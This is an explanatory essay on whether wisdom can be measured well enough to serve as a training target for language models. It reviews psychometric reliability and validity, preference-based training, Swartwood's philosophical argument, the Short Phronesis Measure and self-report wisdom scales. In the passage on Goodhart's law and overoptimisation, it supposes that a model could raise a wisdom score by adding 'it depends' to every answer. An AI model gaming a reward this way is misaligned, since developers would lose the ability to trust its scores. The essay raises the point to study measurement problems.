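# Can wisdom be measured well enough to serve as a training target?

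## What it means to measure wisdom and to train on the result

Psychologists have been trying to measure wisdom for about four decades, using questionnaires, interviews and tasks scored by trained raters. More recently, some AI researchers have asked members of the public which values are wiser than others, hoping to train language models on the answers. A language model produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, and its developers shape its behaviour by rewarding some answers over others. Whether developers can reward wiser answers depends partly on how good the measures of wisdom are, and partly on whether those measures stay good once a model is trained to score well on them. Psychologists have studied the first question and machine learning researchers the second, mostly without drawing on each other's work.

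### How the research began

Psychological research on wisdom began in earnest only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Glück and Weststrate's *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022). Psychologists were unsure how to define such a vague concept, so several started with what laypeople meant by it. In the usual procedure, described in Glück's textbook chapter *Wisdom*, participants listed every characteristic they associated with wisdom and wise people. Researchers merged these into a master list, and new participants rated how central each characteristic was. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that identifies ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the list to a few broad dimensions. In a classic 1980 study, Clayton and Birren found three dimensions: affective (peaceful, empathetic, gentle), reflective (introspective, intuitive) and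 cognitive (knowledgeable, experienced).

A study of this kind establishes what people mean by a word. Other psychologists wanted a theory of wisdom itself, and drew their definitions from philosophy, theology and neighbouring research. In Berlin in the 1980s, Paul Baltes and his co-workers built on research into chess experts and defined wisdom as expert knowledge about the fundamental issues of human life. The sociologist Monika Ardelt objected that wisdom is a matter of personality: a deep desire to understand life, a willingness to see things (oneself included) from several sides, and compassionate love for others. Robert Sternberg emphasised balancing conflicting interests for the sake of a common good. These definitions overlap a good deal, but in 2026 Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* reported that the field still had no single shared definition and that researchers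 disputed whether wisdom is a set of qualities or a way of evaluating situations.

The lack of an agreed definition would matter less if researchers had an independent way to tell who is wise. Glück and Weststrate compare wisdom with firefighting, where expert performance means controlling the fire safely and efficiently, so researchers can start from good outcomes and work back to the skills behind them. There are no clear external criteria for a wise person or wise behaviour, so researchers have to validate every instrument indirectly.

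### A wise person, a wise response and a wiser value

People call different kinds of things wise. A parent whose children misbehave may ask for help from a grandmother whom the whole family considers wise. The family is attributing a lasting quality to a person. Ardelt holds that wisdom is inseparable from an individual's life story, and that nobody acquires it by reading books.

The grandmother's advice can also be wise, and in that case it matters less who gave it. Baltes's view allows this because he took wisdom to be knowledge, which a proverb or a book can contain as well as a person can. If he is right, we can reasonably call a chatbot's answer wise without deciding whether the chatbot itself is wise. On Ardelt's view, it would be much odder to call the answer wise.

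Finally, one can compare what two advisers pay attention to. If one looks at whether the children obey and the other at what they are trying to say by disobeying, an observer may think the second concern wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses "wiser" in this sense. It defines a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to them beyond the choice at hand. Someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and look for a place that allows some intimacy, but only the intimacy counts as a value. The paper then defines "wiser" as a relation between values. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there, perhaps because A clarifies what was important about B or balances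 it against other concerns. This definition gives no value a score of its own, and it covers only what a person considers wiser, whether or not that person is wise.

Training works on responses, but most psychological instruments are designed to measure the person. Self-report scales do this directly, through questionnaires on which people describe themselves. Performance measures do it indirectly, by scoring responses. Participants talk or write about a difficult life problem, raters score each response against set criteria, and the average becomes the participant's wisdom score. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, a synthesis of earlier studies, calls what the two methods measure "phenomenological" and "performative" wisdom, respectively. When AI researchers collect judgments from a crowd, they get evidence about values. Klingefjord and colleagues used such judgments to build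 what they call a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing to the wiser ones.

Evidence that a person is wise does not automatically show that their advice is wise, or the reverse. A person with a high wisdom score may give poor advice when tired or frightened, and someone whose own life is in disarray may write an excellent letter of advice to a stranger. Holding a particular value also does not fully determine what advice to give. Two advisers can both attend to what a child is trying to say, and one of them can still get the answer badly wrong.

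### The terms of measurement

Wisdom is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from answers or behaviour. This inference can go wrong because the measurement is inconsistent or because it consistently captures something other than wisdom.

Reliability means consistency, whether across the items of a questionnaire, across raters or across occasions. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when you step off it and straight back on. Cronbach's alpha and test–retest reliability are the two statistics researchers use most to measure reliability, according to *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng et al., 2018).

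Cronbach's alpha, normally a number between 0 and 1, expresses how well the items of a scale hang together. In a questionnaire about football it will be high if the people who say they never miss a match are also the ones who say they know the league table by heart. When the items are on a common scale, alpha depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of them, r:

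alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha rises with the number of items, k, even when the items are no more closely related. With an average correlation of only 0.2, ten items give an alpha of 0.71 and forty give 0.91. Researchers often accept 0.70 as satisfactory. In *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, Tavakol and Dennick (2011) warn that a value above 0.90 may mean that several items are the same question in different words. They also point out that alpha belongs to the scores of a particular sample, so a figure published for one group of people may not hold for another.

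When people score answers without an answer key, researchers need to know whether the scorers agree. The inter-rater correlation measures how closely two scorers agree in ranking the same answers. Two judges at a baking contest can have a high correlation even if the stricter judge gives every cake two points less. Retest stability is the degree to which the same person gives the same answer, or gets the same score, on a later occasion. If you tell a pollster in March that you would rather live in a village than a city, and say the opposite in April, your answer has low retest stability. The question may have been so vague that you answered more or less at random, or you may have changed your mind for a reason, in which case the poll recorded a real change.

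None of this shows that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. A mathematics exam full of long, wordy problems has weaker construct validity because it partly tests reading. Tavakol and Dennick note that an instrument must be reliable to be valid, but can be reliable without being valid. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is consistent but wrong. The most direct check would be to compare scores with a gold standard, but there is none for wisdom, so researchers have to rely on weaker checks. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not correlate too highly with measures of something different, such as intelligence or cheerfulness (discriminant validity). Validity also depends on how a test is used. A questionnaire that works well for comparing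 age groups in a study would need new evidence of validity before anyone trained a model on its scores.

Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way in different groups, so their scores can be compared. If diners in one city give five stars to any decent meal, and diners in another give them only to exceptional ones, you can't conclude from averages of 4.6 in the first city and 4.1 in the second that the first has better food. Researchers test for invariance in steps. They check whether the items sort into the same dimensions in each group (configural invariance), then whether each item is equally strongly tied to its dimension (metric), and then whether people with the same underlying level give the same answers whichever group they belong to (scalar). Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, which is hard to achieve with a questionnaire translated into several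 languages.

### How a target reaches a model

Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "alignment target" for a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. The target can be a set of example answers, a set of comparisons or a list of principles, and developers train on each in a different way.

All the routes start from a model that has been trained on an enormous amount of text and can continue a passage plausibly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows such a model completing the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by disjointed scraps of what looks like web text. Fine-tuning, which is further training to change how an existing model behaves, turns such a model into one that answers questions.

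In the simplest method, imitation, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word. To make a model wiser this way, they would need wise answers, and therefore someone able to recognise them. Imitation also gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

Comparisons supply the negative half. People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model adapted for the purpose, to give any answer a single number, r, in such a way that the numbers reproduce the choices. The standard formula makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B

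1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73 per cent and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. Next comes reinforcement learning. The model under training writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely, over and over. In a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs themselves. Nothing in the procedure fixes what the people are to compare. Developers can ask them for the more helpful answer, or for the wiser one.

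A third approach uses written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers using principles from a list, and developers fine-tune on the rewritten versions. A model also compares pairs of answers under a stated principle, and these comparisons replace human ones. In a newer variant, a judging model scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for a specific prompt and often weighted. A rater's manual for a psychological wisdom task is already close to a rubric because it has fixed criteria and a numerical scale, which makes it tempting to give the manual to a model and start training.

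Cost is another reason to use a model as the judge. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while machine-made data has little noise but more bias. In measurement terms, a model can easily be a more reliable judge than a human but a less valid one.

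Whichever route developers take, they have to train on answers. A questionnaire score describes a person and doesn't specify what to tell the parent with the disobedient children. A value gives more guidance, but someone or something still has to judge whether a given answer is consistent with it.

### Four tests

A wisdom measure used as a training target has to meet more requirements than one used for research. Four tests cover these requirements.

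1. *Agreement between raters and occasions.* Other qualified judges, or the same judges a few weeks later, should reach much the same verdict. The bar for any two judges need not be very high, because random disagreement averages out over thousands of judgments. A bias that the judges share does not average out, however many of them there are.

2. *Agreement with other measures of the same thing.* If two instruments both carry the name of wisdom and rank the same people or answers differently, a developer who trains on one of them is choosing between constructs, perhaps without knowing it.

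3. *Comparability across groups.* Developers deploy one model to people of many countries and political persuasions. A score that means one thing in one group and something else in another cannot tell them whether the model has become wiser for both.

4. *Survival under optimisation.* The score should go on tracking wisdom while training drives it up.

Psychologists have had little reason to test whether their measures survive optimisation, since people who fill in a questionnaire for a study seldom spend months learning to beat it. Reinforcement learning amounts to that kind of sustained effort. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers actually want, and the algorithm reinforces whatever raises it. Lambert cites the popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and describes the typical course of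 overoptimisation, in which quality improves with the proxy for a while, then gets worse as the proxy keeps rising. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting point, but Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is itself a learned approximation.

Raters measuring wisdom might give credit for acknowledging uncertainty. That criterion is fair if people who acknowledge uncertainty in their answers have also thought carefully, which may well be the case. But a model trained on the score could earn the same credit by adding "it depends" to every answer. Researchers could not detect the difference from the score alone. They would need a second measure of wisdom that was not used in training, and it would be useful only if the two measures agreed before training.

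## The philosophical argument that practical wisdom cannot be measured

A second measure of wisdom helps only if it actually measures wisdom. In *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), the philosopher Jason Swartwood argues that we have no good reason to think any existing measure does. He defines practical wisdom, the usual translation of Aristotle's *phronesis*, as the understanding that enables a person to make reliably excellent decisions about how to live. A person can have theoretical wisdom without it. In *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom* (2022), Swartwood gives the example of Glenda, an imaginary scientist who has mastered chemistry, physics, biology, psychology and mathematics but is casually cruel and has no idea how to handle a quarrel.

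Swartwood sets out his argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if its makers have tied it to clear and representative conditions for success in that field.
2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. People succeed at it when, faced with a specific situation, they can tell what they should do all things considered.
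4. It follows that a test deserves our trust as a measure of practical wisdom only if its makers have tied it to such conditions for decisions of that kind.
5. The makers of existing tests have not done so.

Swartwood concludes that we cannot be confident that existing tests measure practical wisdom or its components. Some questionnaire might still happen to track practical wisdom without anyone being able to tell. He also suspects, for a separate and more tentative reason, that nobody will ever build a test that meets the requirement.

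### Chess, Mess and teaching

The argument depends mostly on the demand for success conditions, which Swartwood supports by looking at how researchers have measured expertise in other fields. In chess, the Elo scale turns tournament results into ratings, so researchers can take any trait that sounds like part of chess expertise and check whether strong players have more of it. Some plausible candidates failed. Early studies found that experts did not think further ahead than novices, and the ability to recall board positions is at best weakly related to playing strength. The "best move task", in which players see a position and choose a move, is a much better measure. Researchers know which move is best from studying experts' games, and they identify the experts by their wins.

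Swartwood then invents a game called Mess, which uses the board and pieces of chess but has no recognisable end. A player wins to the degree that their moves form a coherent and aesthetically pleasing strategy. Players agree that some strategies are better than others, but disagree widely about which. Someone might propose that Mess experts have more experience, remember positions better or can explain the principles of good play, but nobody could check whether people with those traits win more often.

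Teaching lies somewhere between the two games. The Measures of Effective Teaching study followed more than 3,000 American teachers in seven school districts and rated them on a mixture of pupils' earlier test results, other background data, videotaped lessons and pupils' evaluations. When schools then assigned pupils to teachers at random, the ratings predicted how well the pupils did on state tests and on separate mathematics and English assessments. Trained raters also scored each teacher from the videos alone, on best practices such as engaging pupils, managing their behaviour and giving good feedback. Unlike the combined ratings, these scores did not correlate significantly with pupils' gains.

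Swartwood, drawing on the education researchers James Stigler and Kevin Miller, explains that a list of good practices leaves out the judgment that makes a teacher good, since a critical remark may help one pupil and crush another. The comparison was a little unequal because the main measure included past test results, while the observers could judge only from the lessons. But like raters in wisdom research, the observers were applying general criteria to particular performances. Researchers could discover how poorly those criteria worked only because they had the pupils' results.

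Swartwood acknowledges that the teaching example also has a limit. Raising test scores may not be the real goal of teaching, and a measure validated against test scores identifies people who are good at raising them. Success conditions make measurement possible, but someone still has to choose the right ones.

He also uses these cases to distinguish the components of expertise, which experts have and novices tend to lack, from its prerequisites, which experts need but share with novices. Chess experts and beginners both have to know how the pawns move, so a quiz on the rules would not measure chess expertise, however reliable its scores were.

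### What counts as success in a life decision

Few people would deny that reliably making good decisions about how to live is a high-level achievement. *Wisdom as an expert skill* (Swartwood, 2013) defends the stronger claim that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as skilled decision-making in firefighting, but the later argument does not depend on that claim.

Success is harder to define. Suppose you discover that your spouse has paid someone to raise your child's score on a college admissions test. A lawyer can tell you how to stay out of legal trouble, but you still have to decide how much that matters compared with your child's welfare, loyalty to your spouse and fairness to other applicants. Swartwood calls this a decision about what to do "all things considered".

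Another of his cases concerns Maryam, a teacher who knows about autism from her work. Her friend Jules has a three-year-old son who eats only four foods, has tantrums when things are not exactly as he wants them, and takes little interest in other people. Early intervention could help him a lot. But Jules and her husband distrust psychologists, and Jules has made clear she does not want Maryam's opinion. Swartwood thinks there are better and worse ways for Maryam to act, even if we cannot always tell which are which, and that no simple rule identifies the better ones. A maxim such as "do what is best for society" is too vague to guide her, and in some cases it gives implausible advice.

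None of the instruments Swartwood examines scores a decision like Maryam's as better or worse. In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, raters apply general criteria to what people say as they think aloud about a life problem. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale is Ardelt's personality questionnaire, and on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale people report how they reasoned about a conflict of their own. Maryam could admit the limits of her knowledge, consider Jules's view, think through what might happen and look for a compromise, and still do the wrong thing. Her hardest problem is deciding how much her friend's aversion to psychologists should count against the consequences for the child, and no general criterion settles that. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale's designers largely agree, writing in a passage Swartwood quotes that their principles "do not necessarily suggest a single solution or desired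 outcome".

Swartwood makes the same point about character traits. Wise people are compassionate and persevering, but people who lack wisdom can have these traits too. A doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient anguish is acting compassionately but may well be acting unwisely, and a dedicated white nationalist perseveres. Compassion would distinguish wise people from others only if it meant knowing when, how and why to act on one's concern, and a questionnaire item about comforting people does not test that. He concludes that existing instruments probably capture some prerequisites of practical wisdom, and he considers this useful in the way a list of best practices is useful to a trainee teacher.

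### The objections he answers

Swartwood argues that wisdom tests cannot separate people with a little practical wisdom from people with a lot. He does not demand perfect precision, and agrees that a chess rating would still be a good measure if it could not separate players at the very top. He also does not think that disagreement about definitions is itself the obstacle. Psychologists define intelligence in several ways and can measure it under each definition, provided they have success conditions that suit the one they choose.

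A more technical objection is that researchers can sometimes measure expertise without knowing the right answers. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed scoring people with a ratio that rises when they judge different cases differently and similar cases alike. Swartwood replies that a chess player could apply subtle rules with perfect consistency and still lose every game. Measuring wisdom this way is harder still, because someone must first decide which cases are relevantly similar. It takes wisdom to judge, for example, whether Maryam's silence would resemble a carer's lie about medication.

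Some psychologists hold that wisdom is a cultural construct or depends on who is judging. If so, researchers could find out what counts as wise by asking people. Swartwood answers that whole societies have endorsed slavery without making it wise, and that studies of popular beliefs about wisdom rarely ask what someone should do in a particular case. Researchers could also say that they study a different kind of wisdom. He would regret that, because both laypeople and psychologists usually assume that wisdom helps people decide well.

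Swartwood also doubts that anyone will invent a better test. He follows the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who holds that no set of rules would let an unwise person work out what to do in every situation. Chess allows a vast number of positions and moves, but its rules define a winning position exactly. Swartwood suspects that no such definition exists for good decisions about how to live, though he notes that sceptics about measurement have often been wrong.

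This step is weaker than the rest, because success conditions do not have to be rules that an unwise person could follow. A panel of good judges might recognise the better decision in each case without being able to explain how. Researchers could then use the panel's verdicts as an answer key, although finding good judges would be difficult.

Swartwood still wants researchers to study practical wisdom. He suggests that philosophers can work out which abilities it requires, and psychologists can study how people develop them, without either expecting to produce a wisdom score. Similarly, evolutionary theory can explain why the platypus arose, although it could not have predicted the animal.

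### What agreement among experts supplies

In 2010 the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste and colleagues tried to settle what wisdom is by surveying wisdom researchers in successive rounds, a method called a Delphi survey. Thirty experts completed the first round and 27 the second. Most agreed that wisdom is a rare personal quality, distinct from intelligence and spirituality, that people develop through experience and can learn. Most also agreed that researchers can measure it, but their opinion does not answer Swartwood's argument.

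A broader effort began in 2019, when a "Wisdom Task Force" of researchers met to find a consensus. Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the result in 2020 as the "common wisdom model". The first part of the model, perspectival metacognition, is roughly the ability to step back from one's own thinking and consider other points of view. The second, moral aspirations, includes balancing one's own interests with those of others and an orientation towards shared humanity.

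The agreement was weaker than it looks. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) report that the researchers who proposed the model disagreed about its moral half. Ardelt wanted to add compassionate love, another doubted that wisdom needs a moral grounding, and Grossmann called this part of the model underspecified. Kristjánsson and colleagues also point out that people can balance interests through a sense of justice, legal rights and duties, bargaining, or loyalty to their own group, so someone who scored well on "balancing interests" might be doing any of these.

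Both projects supply agreement on traits but no success conditions. The agreement is useful because it tells test makers what to cover and makes it harder for each research group to use the word "wisdom" in its own way. But even more agreement would not help Maryam. As Swartwood explains, wisdom differs from a trait such as introversion because calling someone wise implies that others ought to be wise too. A survey can establish what experts believe about how people ought to live, but determining whether they are right takes moral argument as well as data.

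### Phronesis and the Short Phronesis Measure

Kristjánsson and colleagues think the common model lacks moral substance and propose a model based on Aristotle. In their model, phronesis enables people to notice what is morally important in a situation, to weigh virtues such as honesty and kindness when they conflict, to act on an overall idea of a good life, and to bring their emotions into line with reason.

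They also hold that the excellence of a craft lies in its product, while the excellence of phronesis lies in the process of thinking and acting. Swartwood judges success by whether a person grasped what they ought to do, not by how things turn out, so this contrast is a weak objection to his comparison with chess, where only the result counts. A process of deliberation that regularly misses what one ought to do is hardly excellent. Kristjánsson and colleagues criticize the common model on similar grounds, because taking other perspectives shows how other people see a situation but not which way of seeing it is most appropriate. Their own four functions all presuppose an answer to that question. Phronesis picks out what is really important and produces emotions that fit, but someone still has to judge what is important and which emotions fit in the case at hand.

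Members of the same research group have since built a test, described in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson, 2025). They wrote 189 items, with drafting help from ChatGPT, and gave them to 1,998 people in the UK. Factor analysis produced ten usable groups of items, 107 in total, which became the Short Phronesis Measure. It takes 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers then tried it on new samples of 997 people in the UK and 988 in the US, matched to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity.

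The ten subscales are reasonably reliable. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 in the first sample. When 295 people retook the test about two months later, the correlations between their earlier and later scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. However, the subscales did not combine into the four Aristotelian functions. A statistical model with a single overarching phronesis factor failed to produce a usable solution in either country, so the study gives little support for one overall phronesis score.

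The original pool included items that come close to what Swartwood demands. In twenty-two of them, people read about a situation with two competing considerations and chose where they would strike the balance on a scale from 1 to 7. To score the answers, the researchers needed to know the right balance, and they tried three keys. One always treated the midpoint as correct, one used the point whose choosers had the highest average flourishing, and one gave more credit for more prosocial answers. The pool also included a moral dilemma scored by how closely people's ratings matched those of experts.

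None of these items is in the final test. The researchers kept only groups of items whose answers correlated with one another, and the decision items did not form such a group. This is roughly what one would expect if good decisions depend on the details of each case, though badly written items or a poor answer key would have had the same effect. Of the 107 remaining items, 84 ask people to describe themselves, including how they deliberate, what they aspire to and how they would feel after a good or bad act. The other 23 have right answers, but they test whether people can tell that a choice bears on their character or which two of four virtues are relevant to it. In Maryam's case, that corresponds to noticing that her problem involves both honesty and kindness, which still leaves her to decide what to do.

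McLoughlin and colleagues validated the test mainly against flourishing, as Aristotle's theory suggests, using a questionnaire about people's health, relationships, finances, sense of purpose and character. The score for moral deliberation correlated with people's reports of their own character strengths at 0.39 in the UK and 0.45 in the US, and with emotional health at 0.17 and 0.20. The correlations with character strengths are higher partly because people described their own virtues in both measures. Nearly all the correlations between flourishing and the three subscales with right answers were close to zero.

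Flourishing is the most serious candidate these replies offer for a success condition, because Aristotle held that practical wisdom contributes to a flourishing life. But flourishing applies to a whole life, so it cannot identify which of Maryam's options is better, and money, health and luck affect it whatever she decides. McLoughlin and colleagues themselves note that wise decisions are often painful and may lower people's wellbeing for a time. Researchers who treated the most contented people's choices as correct might therefore mark some of the wisest answers wrong.

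The Jubilee Centre, which developed the test, states on its web page *New Short Phronesis Measure* that "Phronesis can be measured". In a more guarded endorsement on the same page, Grossmann calls measuring wisdom an "almost impossible task". Fowers (2025) supports the programme in *Endorsing Research on the Aristotelian Phronesis Model* but also asks for other forms of measurement. The test shows that researchers can reliably measure several things that Aristotelians consider part of phronesis, but it does not yet show that people with high scores make better decisions.

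### Judging one answer against another

Swartwood's problem directly affects a developer who wants to train a language model on wiser responses. Suppose Maryam asks a chatbot for advice. One answer tells her to bring up an assessment with Jules this week, and another tells her to wait and offer help with the tantrums. Both acknowledge uncertainty, consider everyone's point of view and look for a compromise. A judge who applies general criteria of wise reasoning has to rate them equally. If the developer requires a choice, the judge will have to rely on a personal view of how much the friendship should count against the child's chance of early help. A reward model trained on many such judgments learns to reproduce these views, whether or not they are wise.

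Swartwood argues that human raters using the Berlin criteria cannot tell wiser answers from less wise ones without being arbitrary, because the criteria are too general to settle which specific decisions are wise. A more detailed scenario would not help, since the criteria would still be too general.

Some comparisons are easy. A judge doesn't need a theory of wisdom to mark down an answer that recommends yelling at a partner who has calmly raised a concern about money. General criteria can also filter out an answer that ignores the child altogether, because any wise answer would consider the child. But easy cases are not representative, so getting them right is little evidence that a model is wise.

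For the hard cases, the developer needs people whose judgments of particular decisions deserve trust. Tournament results identify such people in chess, but for wisdom developers would have to rely on reputation, credentials or agreement with other judges, and research on expertise gives some reason for caution about that. Swartwood notes that in some fields the acknowledged experts performed no better than novices. Researchers could discover this only because those fields had results to check.

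## Questionnaires on which people rate themselves

The easiest way to measure wisdom is to ask people about themselves. Participants read statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" and mark how strongly they agree with each. Researchers convert the answers to numbers and average them, first reversing the numbers for statements where agreement suggests less wisdom, so that the strongest disagreement gets the highest score. Nobody has to judge the participant's advice or know what a wise decision would look like. The method is also quick. Thomas, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Abbreviated San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE-7) and Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index (JTWI)*, put the average time for one item of their scale at 5.5 seconds.

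### Four scales and their ideas of wisdom

The psychologist Jeffrey Dean Webster treats wisdom as learning from important life experiences and using the lessons for the good of oneself and others. His Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS) has eight items for each of five components: critical life experience ("I have overcome many painful events in my life"), reminiscence and reflectiveness ("I often think about my personal past"), emotional regulation, openness, and humour ("I can chuckle at personal embarrassments"). Webster includes humour because people can use it to reduce stress and bond with others. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) found that all but one of the items on critical life experience measure only whether a person has had a certain kind of experience, usually a difficult one. Someone who has been through two divorces and a bankruptcy will therefore score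 well on those items even if they learned nothing from the experience.

Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS) is based on her view that wisdom is a matter of personality. It has 14 cognitive items on the wish to understand life ("Ignorance is bliss", reverse-scored), 12 reflective items on seeing things from several sides, and 13 affective items on concern for others ("Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone"). Researchers average the items within each dimension and then average the three results, so compassion makes up a third of the total score. The scale does not score humour or reminiscence. In *Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues*, Ardelt (2017) argues that humour may be an outcome of wisdom and openness to experience a predictor of it, so counting either as part of wisdom dilutes the concept.

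Michael Levenson and his colleagues define wisdom as self-transcendence. *Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) summarizes this as accepting oneself as one is, not needing power or fame to feel worth something, and feeling connected to others and the world at large. The original Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI) asked people how their view of life had changed over ten years ("Material things mean less to me"). A revised version asks about the present, with items such as "I often have a sense of oneness with nature" and "Whatever I do to others, I do to myself". Ten of its 35 items concern alienation; Glück and her colleagues scored only the other 25.

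The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) is based on a review of other researchers' definitions. Dilip Jeste, the psychiatrist behind the 2010 survey of wisdom experts, and his co-workers picked the six most common components and linked them to a tentative model of the brain regions involved. The 24 items cover pro-social behaviour ("I treat others the way I would like to be treated"), emotional regulation, self-reflection, acceptance of other people's values, decisiveness ("I have trouble making decisions", reversed) and social advising. The researchers had intended the last component to cover general knowledge of life, but the items that correlated with one another were mostly about giving advice, so they renamed it. Jeste, Thomas and colleagues (2021) then added four items on spirituality in *Is spirituality a component of wisdom?*, although only 5 of the 23 definitions in their earlier review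 had included it. The total score is the average of all 28 items, so a person must now strongly disagree with "There is no existence of the soul after death" to get the highest score.

These choices can change who counts as wise. A retired nurse might have had an easy life, seldom think about the past, work hard to help other people with their problems, and be sure that death is the end. She would earn credit for compassion on the 3D-WS. She would lose points on the SAWS for her easy life and for seldom thinking about the past, and on the SD-WISE for her view of death. If she has never felt at one with nature, she would also lose points on the ASTI.

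### How consistent the answers are

Most of the scales are reliable by the usual standards. The figures for Carinthia, a province of Austria, come from Glück and colleagues, who gave three of the scales to 170 people there.

| Scale | Items | Answer options | Developers' alpha | Alpha in Carinthia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAWS | 40 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3D-WS | 39 | 5 | 0.71 to 0.85 for the three dimensions | 0.86 (dimensions 0.61 to 0.77) |
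| ASTI | 10 on self-transcendence in the original, 25 in the revision | 4 in the revision | 0.75 (original) | 0.83 (revision) |
| SD-WISE | 24, later 28 | 5 | 0.72 (24 items), 0.74 (28 items) | not included |

Ardelt also reported a correlation of 0.85 between people's 3D-WS scores on two occasions ten months apart. McLoughlin and colleagues found much lower correlations for the subscales of the Short Phronesis Measure, though a total score is normally steadier than the scores of its parts.

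Several groups have shortened the scales for use in large surveys. Leeman, Knight and colleagues cut the SAWS to 15 items using data from 709 people in Australia. Fung, Chow and Cheung (2020), in *Development and validation of a brief self-assessed wisdom scale*, cut it to nine using data from 157 older adults. *Development of a 12-Item Abbreviated Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS-12)* used data from 1,546 adults aged 21 to 100.

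To build the seven-item SD-WISE, Thomas and his co-workers tried all 16,384 ways of taking one item from each component and looked for the sets that best fitted a single underlying factor. Scores on the short form correlated at 0.92 with scores on the full scale, partly because the seven items are in both. Reliability on omega, an index similar to alpha, was 0.84 for the full scale and 0.74 for the short form. The full scale's alpha in the table is lower than its omega, apparently because Jeste and his co-workers calculated alpha from the seven component scores instead of the 28 items.

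Alpha also fell from 0.77 to 0.74 when Jeste and his co-workers added spirituality, even though a longer scale usually has a higher alpha. The six older components correlate with one another at about 0.37 on average, but spirituality correlates with them at only 0.12 to 0.29. On statistical grounds alone, they would have dropped it, but they kept it as an option because it was associated with mental health and might improve predictions. Those are reasons to measure spirituality, but they only weakly support counting it as part of wisdom.

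Part of the high alpha of the SAWS may come from items that nearly repeat each other, a problem Tavakol and Dennick warn about. For example, one subscale with an alpha of 0.88 includes both "I often think about my personal past" and an item on how remembering earlier days brings insight. The four pro-social items of the SD-WISE are more varied, covering keeping friends, helping when needed, treating others well and returning a stranger's twenty-dollar bill. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* (Al-Refae and colleagues, 2021) reports an alpha of only 0.45 for these items, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.17 between them. Many honest people are bad at keeping friends, so answers to these items need not correlate strongly. Researchers could raise alpha by asking four questions about friendship, but they would then measure less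 of what they mean by pro-social behaviour.

### The trouble with describing oneself as wise

Suppose two people rate how much they agree with the statement "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". A man who has never noticed himself being one-sided agrees strongly. A woman who remembers being one-sided in an argument with her sister last week chooses the middle of the scale. He gets the higher score, though her answer shows more of the quality the item is meant to measure.

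Glück and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for wisdom, because wisdom includes self-reflection and wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise. Items about competence, such as "I am good at identifying subtle emotions within myself", are particularly prone to it, since most people judge their own competence poorly. A larger sample won't correct the error if the wisest people rate themselves too low and the least reflective rate themselves too high.

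Most people describe themselves favourably. The control group in Carinthia, drawn mostly from a random sample of residents, averaged 4.27 out of 6 on the SAWS, 3.60 out of 5 on the 3D-WS and 3.07 out of 4 on the ASTI, all above the midpoint. Averages this high leave the scales limited room to separate a fairly wise person from a very wise one. They don't prove that people were flattering themselves, because nobody knows what an average person ought to score.

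Psychologists distinguish between self-deception, which is sincerely holding too favourable a view of oneself, and impression management, which is trying to look good to others. Ardelt found no relationship between the 3D-WS and a measure of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. But Taylor and colleagues, whose results Glück and her co-workers report, found that the 3D-WS correlated at 0.20 with self-deception and at 0.24 with impression management, and the SAWS at 0.26 with self-deception. These correlations are modest, since squaring them shows that each pair of measures shares between 4 and 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Research participants gain little by looking wise, so an employer who used the same questionnaire to choose managers should expect more impression management.

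Asking about unusual experiences might reduce people's tendency to choose answers that make them look good. Glück and her co-workers suggest that typical social desirability may affect the ASTI less, because people who have never felt that they do to themselves what they do to others may not see why agreeing with that item would be impressive. But these people may simply find the item confusing.

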